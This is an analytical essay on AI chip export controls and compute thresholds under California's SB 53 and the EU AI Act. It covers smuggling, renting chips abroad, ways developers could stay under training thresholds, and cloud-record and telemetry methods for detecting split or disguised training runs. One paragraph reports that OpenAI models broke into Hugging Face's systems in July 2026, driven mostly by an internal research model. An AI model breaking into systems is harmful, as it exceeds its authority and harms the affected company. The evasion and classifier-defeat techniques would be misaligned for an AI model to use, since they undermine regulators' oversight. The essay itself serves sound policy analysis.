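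Trade figures can also mislead. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, and many people took this as a sign of smuggling. Nvidia said that customers used Singapore for invoicing and had the chips sent elsewhere, and that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. That explains the gap between billing and shipping, but not where the chips ended up. In October 2026 agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business. According to the indictment, the company sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, with false papers about who would use them.

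All these signs come from smugglers whom investigators caught, so they may partly reflect where investigators looked. Nobody has published how often honest buyers show the same signs, and the equivalent rate is also unknown for most structuring reports. *5G CATS* points out that in the Los Angeles and Earthmade cases, investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years afterwards. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chips to report their location, passed a House committee in March 2026.

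### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid the limits without smuggling by using chips outside China. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data. They planned to train AI models there on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

The first rule restricted chips by destination, so a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in another country to buy them. The 2023 rule therefore required a licence for sales to any company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer was located. But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a Malaysian owner. BIS had advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing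 Capabilities* (2026). In 2023 BIS knew from public reporting that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad, and it asked cloud companies whether they should have to check who their customers were.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much wider licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which left companies unsure about the older rules as well. In May 2026 BIS had to confirm that sales to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

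A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers some remote renting of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or a few other countries. Data centres that already provide that much have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also restores or adds licence requirements for chips going to many other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

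The export limit of 12 million TPP is equal to about 758 H100s. If the 300 servers in Malaysia had eight H100s each, they would have come to about 38 million TPP, more than three times the limit. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. Chips with that much computing power, running at full speed without a break, would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to reach 10^26. So a Chinese company could stay just under the export limit and still train a model that crosses the EU's threshold, though probably not the American ones.

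Anyone who wants to stay under 12 million TPP can try splitting again. The rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers," which are sites that share work and data over a network as if they were one. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators, each operator might be under the limit. But to train one model on all 2,100 chips, the company would have to connect the sites, and they might then count as linked. It could still train a smaller model at each site without connecting them. Morrison Foerster has already advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

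### How BIS found out, and how long it took

Nvidia advertised its redesigned chips, so BIS could see exactly where its definitions were weak without having to investigate. BIS still took about a year to respond to the A800, and the government took about 18 months from the 2023 rule to restrict the H20. By then buyers had large numbers of both. The government responded even more slowly to chip renting, three years after describing the practice in an official rule.

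BIS learned about people and routes from smuggling cases. It cited the risk of diversion when it extended its licence requirement to exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. But a prosecution depends on evidence about particular shipments, and the cases can't show what share of all smuggling has been detected.

Renting abroad left very little official evidence because it was legal and nobody had to report it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which announced the new rule, gives no figure for how much computing power Chinese companies were using abroad. Licence applications should provide the first systematic records of lawful renting. Applicants for H200 licences already have to list remote users in China and several other countries, according to BIS. These records won't cover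 operators who don't apply.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones, but that the controls can't themselves provide these abilities. The density limit helps with part of the last task, because officials can calculate a chip's density before it goes on sale.

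### From a sales ban to a duty to report

Chip controls can stop a Chinese company from getting the equipment it needs, while most AI thresholds only require a developer to report and take some precautions. Smugglers risk up to 20 years in prison because buyers will pay a great deal for chips they can't get legally. A developer that reports a model under California's law loses some staff time and privacy but can still train the model, so far fewer developers should be willing to lie about it. If evasion is rarer but regulators flag honest developers just as often, a larger share of flags will be false alarms.

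Nvidia also had to tell customers what the H20 could do, and they could test it. A developer that keeps a training run at 9.5 × 10^25 operations has no similar need to publish the figure, and nobody can measure it reliably from the finished model. An AI regulator might therefore never learn of such a run. The mismatched records that exposed smugglers may be missing too, if the developer owns its chips and no seller, shipper or customer sees the run.

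The way BIS wrote its rules carries over better. The 2022 rule failed quickly because it covered only chips that reached both of its limits, so Nvidia lowered link speed, which mattered less to its customers. California's strictest duties also apply only to developers that exceed two limits, one on compute and one on revenue. A large company can't easily cut its revenue, so it would cut compute. This weakness is smaller than the 2022 rule's, because compute matters much more to a developer than link speed did to Nvidia's customers. Better data or methods can replace some compute, however.

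BIS also moved from asking where a chip was going to asking who owned the buyer, and then whom the data centre served. Each question was harder to avoid by relocating, but also harder for a seller to answer. A data centre operator in Malaysia knows where its chips are but may not know who ultimately owns a customer that signed up through a company in Singapore, and the seller of the chips knows even less. The 2026 rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the use, so, as with structuring, prosecutors have to prove what the defendant knew.

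## Which ways of staying below an AI threshold do the laws already count?

A developer can use a lot of compute on a model and still have a low official total if the law doesn't count all of it. The first chip rule failed because of what it measured, and a compute threshold can fail the same way.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier model. The European Commission's guidelines include an annex on what to count, and its general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

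### What goes into the total

After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data chosen for particular skills or behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scoring system is often another AI model, called a reward model. Developers also use existing models to write training data, known as synthetic data.

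| Compute spent on | Counts under SB 53? | Counts under the EU guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Unclear | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Unclear | No |
| Training a reward model | Unclear | No |
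| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Unclear | Yes |
| Answering users' requests after release | No | No |

Under the EU's rule on discarded data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. The exception for public data leaves a small gap. If a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^24 to generate private data, its total is 1.1 × 10^25, and it must notify the Commission. If it publishes the data, the total seems to fall to 8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Commission made the exception because developers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public data. That is a fair reason, but it doesn't apply to data a developer generated itself. Few companies would give competitors their training data just to avoid notifying the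 Commission, though.

California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer with ten times those figures could argue that generating it comes before training and doesn't count toward the threshold.

The EU also leaves out safety testing and research that contributes only through what staff learn from it. Both exclusions seem sensible, since a developer near the threshold shouldn't have a reason to test less. Unlike the chip rules, the EU gives every counted operation the same weight, whatever the bit length of the numbers. The guidelines accept estimates within 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

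### When a model gets more training

Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and later trains it further with another 5 × 10^25. Neither step reaches California's threshold of 10^26, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 adds up the steps if the same developer does both, even a year apart, so the result is a frontier model. The law also counts compute that a developer intends to use, so a company that planned both steps has duties when it begins the first. A company that decides on the second step later has them when that step begins. This simple form of compute structuring works only if the developer also hides one of the steps.

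However, the law counts compute for each model, not for each company. A developer could make two copies of the first model and train each differently with another 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in all, but each finished model would total 9 × 10^25 and fall outside the law.

The law is much less clear when the base model came from someone else. Many companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose an unrelated company downloads the 6 × 10^25 model and adds the 5 × 10^25 itself. SB 53 counts the original training run towards the model's total and sets no condition on who did it, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to reach the threshold, and neither company has used that much. On a narrow reading, there would be a frontier model but no frontier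 developer, so nobody would have to report. On a broad reading, the first company's compute counts towards the second's, because the definition of a developer refers back to the rule for counting the model's total.

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, thinks the statute seems to support the broad reading but sees problems with both readings. Airbnb makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the broad reading, Airbnb could technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service. It might not know this had happened, because Alibaba hasn't published how much compute it used to train Qwen. On the narrow reading, companies that build AI products, such as Cursor and Harvey, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer abilities close to the best available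 with little oversight.

Curl's compromise would count all the compute but cover only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would spare Airbnb but add another definition to argue over. He suggests that the California Department of Technology make the change, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, still listed which companies such rules should cover among the choices California faced in November 2026.

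*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the law, asks whether the original developer of a model already over the threshold has to update its public report when someone else substantially alters the model. If the model is open-weight, the developer may never find out about the alteration.

The EU has a specific rule for modified models. If the example is scaled down by a factor of ten, the two steps use 6 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each below the EU threshold of 10^25 but together above it. If one provider does both, the Commission treats them as stages of the same model, even if the second comes after release, and the provider must notify. If an unrelated company does the second step, the Commission regards that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to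 train the original. Here it used 83%, so the second company is a provider. Because the guidelines also count the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds on, the company's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and it must notify.

This rule handles the Airbnb problem better than Curl's. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, so a customer service bot would stay far below a third. If a company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the Commission requires it to use a fixed limit instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the original model is in the systemic-risk class. If that original really took 6 × 10^25, a third of it would be 2 × 10^25, six times the fixed limit, so companies that make large modifications have a reason to find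 out the real figure.

But the one-third rule also has a gap just below the threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated one adds 2 × 10^24, the finished model has been trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The addition is only 22% of the original, so the second company doesn't become a provider, and the first company's model is still below the threshold. It appears that neither has to notify.

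Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower cutoff, 15%, in a different setting. They were writing about President Biden's executive order, which left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from a second main training run in disguise, and looked for the smallest amount of extra compute that reliably makes a model better. In earlier experiments on how models improve with scale, a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors, varied by about 1% through chance. They therefore looked for a 2% improvement and calculated the extra compute that would produce it:

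0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%, and they would have ignored any smaller increase. SB 53 and the EU instead count all the fine-tuning that a developer does on its own model. A model at 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP would become a frontier model in California after 3 × 10^24 FLOP of routine safety training, an increase of about 3%. Developers can plan for this by leaving some room below the threshold, so the simpler rule doesn't seem to burden them much.

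### Distillation and the teacher that stays at home

Distillation means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, which learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of the compute that ChatGPT did. They estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut training compute by up to ten times without losing ability. That seems too high as a general rule, because it relies partly on students being smaller than their teachers, which doesn't show that they are equally good. In the one direct comparison they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

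The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data. If training the teacher took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, generating the data took 10^24, and training the student took 6 × 10^24, the student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation. A student with new parameters is hard to describe as a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count in California either, although Curl thinks officials may need to include it.

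The Commission's guidelines define a model broadly because techniques such as distillation make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a provider makes a student model by trimming down its own large model, the Commission might treat the student as a later stage of the same model, subject to the large model's duties. That is harder to argue for a student with its own main training run.

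Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model below the threshold. They point out that whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they check for unreleased models.

SB 53 would still regulate a company that keeps its teacher model internal and releases only a student below the threshold, but it wouldn't require a public report on the student its customers use. Training a model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer whether or not it releases the model. A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover the risks of internal use, and the developer must normally send the state a confidential summary of those risks every three months. A public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to a third party,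 so the teacher doesn't need one while it stays internal. The student doesn't need one because it is below the threshold.

How EU law treats the teacher model depends on whether using a model only in-house counts as placing it on the market. The Commission says it does if the model is used in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties. Training a student model that the company then sells looks like such a process. The company could reply that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and that making training data is development. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court has ruled on the question.

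In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's report attributed the largest confirmed part of the break-in to a research model used only internally. Andrš uses the case to ask how far the AI Act covers unreleased models.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. The first is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own compute. This would cover a company with a hidden teacher, but it would reach much further, because many students are built by developers who don't own the teacher. A team of six built Orca on the outputs of another company's models, and under this rule it could have faced the duties written for the largest developers. The second is to divide the threshold by ten for distilled models, giving 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Pistillo and Villalobos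 thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organizations had passed 10^24 by the end of 2024, but that count must be much higher by now. If distillation really saves closer to two and a half times the compute, the lower threshold would also cover many students that are less capable than an ordinary model at the full threshold.

### Related companies

Suppose a parent company has three subsidiaries that each carry out one stage of a model's training, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP apiece. The model's total is 1.2 × 10^26, but each subsidiary has used only a third of that. SB 53 adds together the revenue of "affiliates", meaning companies under common control, for its $500 million revenue test, but it doesn't say to add together their compute. The subsidiaries could argue that the omission was deliberate. The state could answer that a parent has "used" compute when it directs its subsidiaries to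 use it. The state probably has the better argument, since somebody must have trained the model, but a few extra words in the definition would remove the doubt.

The EU guidelines are clearer. Work done on a provider's behalf counts as the provider's own, and a company that commissions a model and puts its own name on it is the provider. If several organizations build a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. If a provider trains three models separately and then combines their weights, the compute for all three counts. Under the one-third rule, though, a sister company that claimed to be acting independently could add 30% to a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and take it to 1.17 × 10^25 without becoming a provider. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the model's weights may be an important factor. Splitting the work between cloud accounts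 doesn't change the legal total, only how easily anyone can see it.

### Training abroad

Neither law exempts a model because its developer trained it in another country. SB 53 applies to a person who has trained a frontier model, without specifying where, so a Californian company can't avoid the law by using a data centre in Norway. The statute doesn't specify what connection to California a foreign developer must have. The state's attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties, would presumably have trouble collecting them from a company with no business in California.

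The EU's rule depends on whether a model is on the EU market, and it has a provision for companies that try to stay off that market. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and supplies it, outside the EU, to an Italian firm that builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in Rome. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the Singaporean company to be its provider. The company can avoid this if its terms clearly and unequivocally rule out the EU, even for use inside other companies' products. The Italian firm then becomes the provider, with all the systemic-risk duties.

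This handles relocation better than the first chip export rule did, because a developer has to give up its European customers to escape the duties. But it can leave those duties with a company that has no training records and may be unable to change the model. The Italian firm would probably look for another supplier, which may be what the Commission intended.

### Abuse or ordinary engineering?

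Pistillo and Villalobos call these techniques potential loopholes. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued that a compute threshold encourages providers to get their models under it without making them any less dangerous. That incentive exists, but most of the techniques are older than the thresholds. The best-known paper on distillation dates from 2015, eight years before the Biden order. Companies distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and by 2024 most of the leading models had gone through some fine-tuning. A distilled model at 7 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make sense even without a threshold, unlike the H20 chip, which is hard to explain except as a response to the export limits.

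Even a complete count of compute would miss some savings. A developer can enlarge an existing model by adding untrained parameters, so that the new model starts with part of its learning done. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20% to 76% from this technique. The EU counts the compute used to train the old parameters, but that may be only 1% of the total, so most of the saving remains. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for enlarged models, perhaps to as little as 2 × 10^25 in the United States. Each efficient technique would then need its own lower threshold, and developers that combined several would struggle to work out which one applied to them. The rules would lose much of the simplicity that made compute an attractive measure.

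Developers can also use more compute to answer each request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 on some tasks. Neither California nor the EU counts this extra compute. The developer has to pay for it on every answer, which limits the method's appeal. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to convert the extra compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. That would be awkward to apply, because the same model can use very different amounts on different requests, and developers are supposed to know before training whether the law applies.

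The American cash rules count transactions mechanically, but they also make it a crime to split money on purpose to stay below the threshold. The AI laws have only the count, so a developer who deliberately exploits a gap in it breaks no law, and a regulator has no reason to ask about motives. The EU can partly make up for this because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. If a distilled model performed as well as the most advanced models, the Commission could impose the systemic-risk duties without proving why the company had built it that way. California has no such power, so it would have to change its definition first.

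## Can cloud records reveal a training run split into parts?

A law can add up the parts of a training run, but someone first has to notice that they exist and belong to one model. When a developer rents its chips, the compute provider has a good chance of noticing, because it bills each customer for the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Banks can see their customers' cash in a similar way. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, start from this comparison and work out how providers could detect compute structuring. They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical.

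The proposal would need new rules, because none of the four AI laws requires compute providers to report what their customers train. President Biden's order, since revoked, told the Commerce Department to propose requiring such reports about foreign customers training very large models.

### What providers would have to record

Seferis and Fist describe three categories of compute structuring. They consider training in stages the easiest and cheapest, because the technical work hardly changes. The developer passes the partly trained model from one job to the next and may use a different account or provider each time. A developer could also run several jobs at once, each training its own copy of the model on different data, and regularly combine the results. Finally, it could disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation.

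Their method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can run a frontier training job, because few companies can afford the equipment.
- Those providers can record what each job uses, such as chips, running time and traffic between machines, without looking at the customer's code or data.
- They carry out know-your-customer checks, so they know who is behind each job.
- They share what they know about large jobs with each other or with a central regulator, using codes instead of customers' names if necessary.
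- A developer that splits a run still wants the finished model within about 18 months.

Providers already collect most of these records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates monitoring through billing records as possible now and know-your-customer checks as possible in the near term. Sharing the information is harder, and Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure and a body to run it.

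### How the two algorithms work

The first algorithm sorts jobs. If a customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts that. Otherwise, the provider compares three figures with fixed limits: the total operations the rented chips could perform, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. A job above all three limits counts as "training", a job above one or two as "potentially training", and a job below all three as "non-training".

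The second algorithm adds up a customer's flagged jobs. For every period between the customer's earliest and latest jobs, it totals the jobs that ran one after another, the jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a certain amount of data, and combinations of the two. The customer goes on a list for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold or if the average number of operations per second is too high.

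Suppose a customer runs four training jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, in February, April, June and August. Each job is below the American threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26, so the algorithm flags the customer. A bank's total, by contrast, resets each day.

### Why the screen starts at 10^24 FLOP

If the first algorithm looked only for jobs above 10^26 FLOP, it could miss all four of those jobs, and the second would have nothing to add up. Seferis and Fist therefore suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP for single jobs, which is 1% of the legal threshold. A developer would then have to split a run at the legal threshold into more than 100 parts to keep each one below the limit. The same percentage of the EU's threshold would give a limit of about 10^23 FLOP.

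The limit on operations per second covers developers that split a run into very many small parts. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model without exceeding it would take at least three to four years. They don't give a figure, but 10^26 FLOP spread over three years is about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP a second, the top speed of roughly 1,070 H100s.

They choose these long periods because a frontier model loses value quickly. A large training run typically takes about 100 days, and they assume that no developer would accept one much longer than 18 months. If detection forces a developer to take three years or more, they call the result "effectively safe", because newer models will have overtaken the hidden one and regulators will have had time to react.

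The 18-month figure comes from a model of the longest training run worth doing. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the same model with newer figures:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the length, in years, of the longest worthwhile run. The other terms are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for computing power per dollar, software efficiency and spending on AI. If those factors are 1.37, 3 and 3.5, the logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, and T is about four and a half months. At that pace, 18 months is a cautious limit. But if an international agreement slowed AI progress to the rates Rahman assumes for that case, T would be 740 days, and a patient developer would have more reason to train slowly.

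### How many customers would it flag?

Seferis and Fist argue that their method would catch each kind of structuring they consider, except jobs that exchange almost no data. They didn't run the method on real records, and the cloud data that companies have published doesn't represent frontier training well, so the method has no measured detection or false-alarm rate. They expect some false alarms but think an unnecessary inspection is better than a missed training run, especially since few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

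The algorithms would flag many more companies than that. The second one flags a customer for high computing speed alone, so a company that rented 1,100 H100s for one day would exceed the three-year limit. Its chips could have performed only about 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the American threshold. The world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), enough for more than 14,000 customers of that size. For the EU's threshold, the limit would be only about 107 H100s.

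Many of the flagged customers wouldn't be training anything. A company with a popular chatbot needs many chips day and night, and Heim and Egan (2023) point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that serving a large number of users can take more compute than training the model did. The first algorithm would therefore label most large AI services "potentially training".

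The second algorithm also adds together unrelated jobs. If a company trains twelve separate models in a year with 10^25 FLOP each, its total of 1.2 × 10^26 triggers an inspection, although no single model comes near 10^26. A provider could avoid some of these false alarms by checking whether the output of one job became the starting point of the next. A partly trained frontier model is a very large file, and Seferis and Fist already assume that providers can record the size of uploads and downloads. They use data transfers to link jobs that run at the same time, but not jobs that run one after another.

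### Which jobs would it miss?

The second algorithm starts with one customer. If three subsidiaries each open an account for one stage of a model's training, it counts three customers below the threshold unless the provider knows that they have the same parent company. Its accuracy therefore depends on the know-your-customer check. A regulator could instead look for large data transfers between accounts that appear unrelated.

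The assumption of fewer than ten providers counts only companies that can run a whole frontier job. Running part of one takes much less equipment. A thousand H100s at full speed perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and many more than ten companies can rent out a thousand chips. The number of providers matters if the regulator needs records from all of them, although Seferis and Fist say the exact number doesn't. Some providers will be in countries that don't take part.

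The method also leaves out developers that own their data centres, as Google does. No outside company bills them for chips, so the only records of the training run are the developer's own, and checking those records requires an audit.

### Customer checks and early warnings

Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Egan, then a student at the Harvard Kennedy School, suggested a way to link accounts at different providers. They were responding to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 question about Chinese companies' remote access to chips. They advised against a general ban. Instead, they wanted compute providers to check the identity of any customer using more than 10^26 operations, and to refuse that much compute to companies on the US government's list of restricted entities.

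Under their plan, providers would keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access. To deal with shell companies, the check would cover the customer's real owners and key staff, which should make it much easier to connect the three subsidiaries.

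Providers would also share information about customers approaching the threshold. Because privacy and antitrust law prevent competing companies from simply exchanging customer lists, Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere.

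The warning levels are too high to detect a split run. A customer that divides a threshold-sized run equally among three providers uses about 33% of the threshold at each, so its usage never reaches the 50% warning level. The comparison would have to start much lower, perhaps at the 1% that Seferis and Fist use for single jobs. That would bring in far more customers. At the prices Heim and Egan used in 2023, a run of 10^26 operations cost at least $350 million, so a job of 10^24 would cost about $3.5 million. Many companies spend that much on cloud services.

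Heim and Egan thought the burden would be small compared with banking, where they put the 2022 cost of customer checks in the United States and Canada at $56.7 billion. They were probably right for identity checks at a threshold of 10^26 operations. Sharing data on every customer above 1% of that threshold would cost more, though providers could automate most of the extra work because they already have the billing records.

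They also recommended less detailed monitoring of all use below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. A sharp rise in small jobs from China might mean that developers there were structuring, that they were sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training, or that more Chinese companies had started using AI. It's impossible to tell from a regional total which explanation is right or who the customers are, so the total is useful mainly for deciding when to look at individual records. It would still have given the Bureau of Industry and Security some idea of how much American cloud computing Chinese companies were using.

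### Telling training from other work

If providers could reliably separate training from other heavy computing, they could drop the chatbot companies from the list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that earlier classifiers, which learn to recognize types of jobs from examples, identified training with 95% accuracy. But nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their training.

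Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran that test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip included training, running finished models, scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they recorded nine basic readings from the chip, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings contain nothing about the customer's data or model, and collecting them doesn't slow the job.

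Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time when it judged 30 seconds of readings. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then invented 20 families of disguise and retrained the classifier on them. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they repeatedly trained it without one family and then tested it on that family. On average, it caught 95.2% of the disguised training.

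The classifier did worst against opponents who had studied its inner workings. It caught between 43% and 87% of their jobs when it hadn't seen their disguise before, and all of the jobs once the disguise was in its training examples. Rahman and Tajdari compare these opponents to a developer who infiltrates the regulator and steals the classifier, so regulators have good reason to keep such a tool secret and update it often.

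Disguises worked least well on training jobs that used several chips, which are the jobs regulators would care about most. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of these disguised runs, because traffic between the chips gave it more evidence. Training also uses more energy than running a finished model. For each piece of text, it adds a second pass through the model that takes about twice as much computation as the first, roughly tripling the total. A developer can spread out the extra energy use or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it.

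The largest of these experiments used eight chips, and the runs lasted less than three minutes on average, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for months. A long job would give the classifier many more readings, which should reduce random mistakes, but the extra readings wouldn't help with a lawful job that resembles training the whole time.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 large jobs, of which 2,000 are training. At the measured rates, the classifier would flag about 1,978 of the training jobs and 245 of the others, cutting the list by more than three quarters. But training a model is lawful, and nearly all of the 1,978 flagged training jobs would belong to customers who aren't evading anything. Almost every flag would therefore be a false alarm for a regulator looking for split runs, who would still need to add up each customer's jobs to find them.

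The results also assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud customer doesn't control the hardware its software runs on, so the provider can usually trust the readings. But a developer with its own data centre could send the regulator false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that preventing this would take tamper-resistant chips, signed readings and protected monitoring software.

### Does distributed training make thresholds useless?

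Until recently a frontier run had to take place in one building, because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange compressed updates. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) recommend distinguishing distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which many contributors lend chips over the internet without central control.

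The policy writer Dean Ball made the sceptics' case in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, after the governor of California vetoed an earlier AI bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required data centres to check only those customers using enough compute to train a covered model. Ball argues that people can learn from such a rule exactly how to avoid the check, by dividing a run among sites and staying below the limit at each one. He expects the technique to improve because almost everyone in AI has a use for it. Large companies want to get around local power shortages, universities want to pool their chips, and Chinese developers want to make the most of the chips they have.

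Ball acknowledges that when he wrote, it wasn't clear whether developers could split a frontier run across data centres with different owners or mix different types of chip. He also wasn't very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide its compute this way. His argument is therefore stronger against thresholds as a permanent system than against thresholds for the few well-known companies.

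Mueller (2025) objects more broadly in *Rethinking AI Governance*, arguing that AI can't be clearly separated from the rest of computing and that many plans to govern it are either unworkable or would concentrate too much power. This is a reasonable warning about proposals to watch every computer, but it is a weaker objection to a rule covering a few thousand chips or more, because specialized AI chips are much easier to separate from ordinary computing than AI software is.

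The usual reply to the sceptics is that a few companies own most of the capacity, even when the sites are spread out. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Heim and Konstantin Pilz, another compute researcher, said that only about a dozen companies own data centres capable of supplying a frontier run. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information on customers who rent from several of them. Heim and Pilz also expected the sites and the fibre-optic cables between them to be too large to hide. Transformer adds that this argument may weaken as developers use more reinforcement learning, which needs chips to exchange data less often.

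Companies already commonly distribute training across sites. Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models whose developers used several data centres. This is a problem for Seferis and Fist, who treat data leaving a training job as suspicious. They thought such traffic would be easy to detect even if new methods cut it a thousandfold, partly because it would follow a regular pattern. Kryś and colleagues are less confident, and think the pattern could be made harder to recognize. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over the internet exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues agree that monitoring traffic might reveal jobs split among providers, but doubt that it will work unless the providers share information.

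Decentralized training projects are still small. According to Epoch AI, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2025, about a thousandth of the compute behind the largest models. Their scale had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so catching up would take about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI thinks decentralized projects are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

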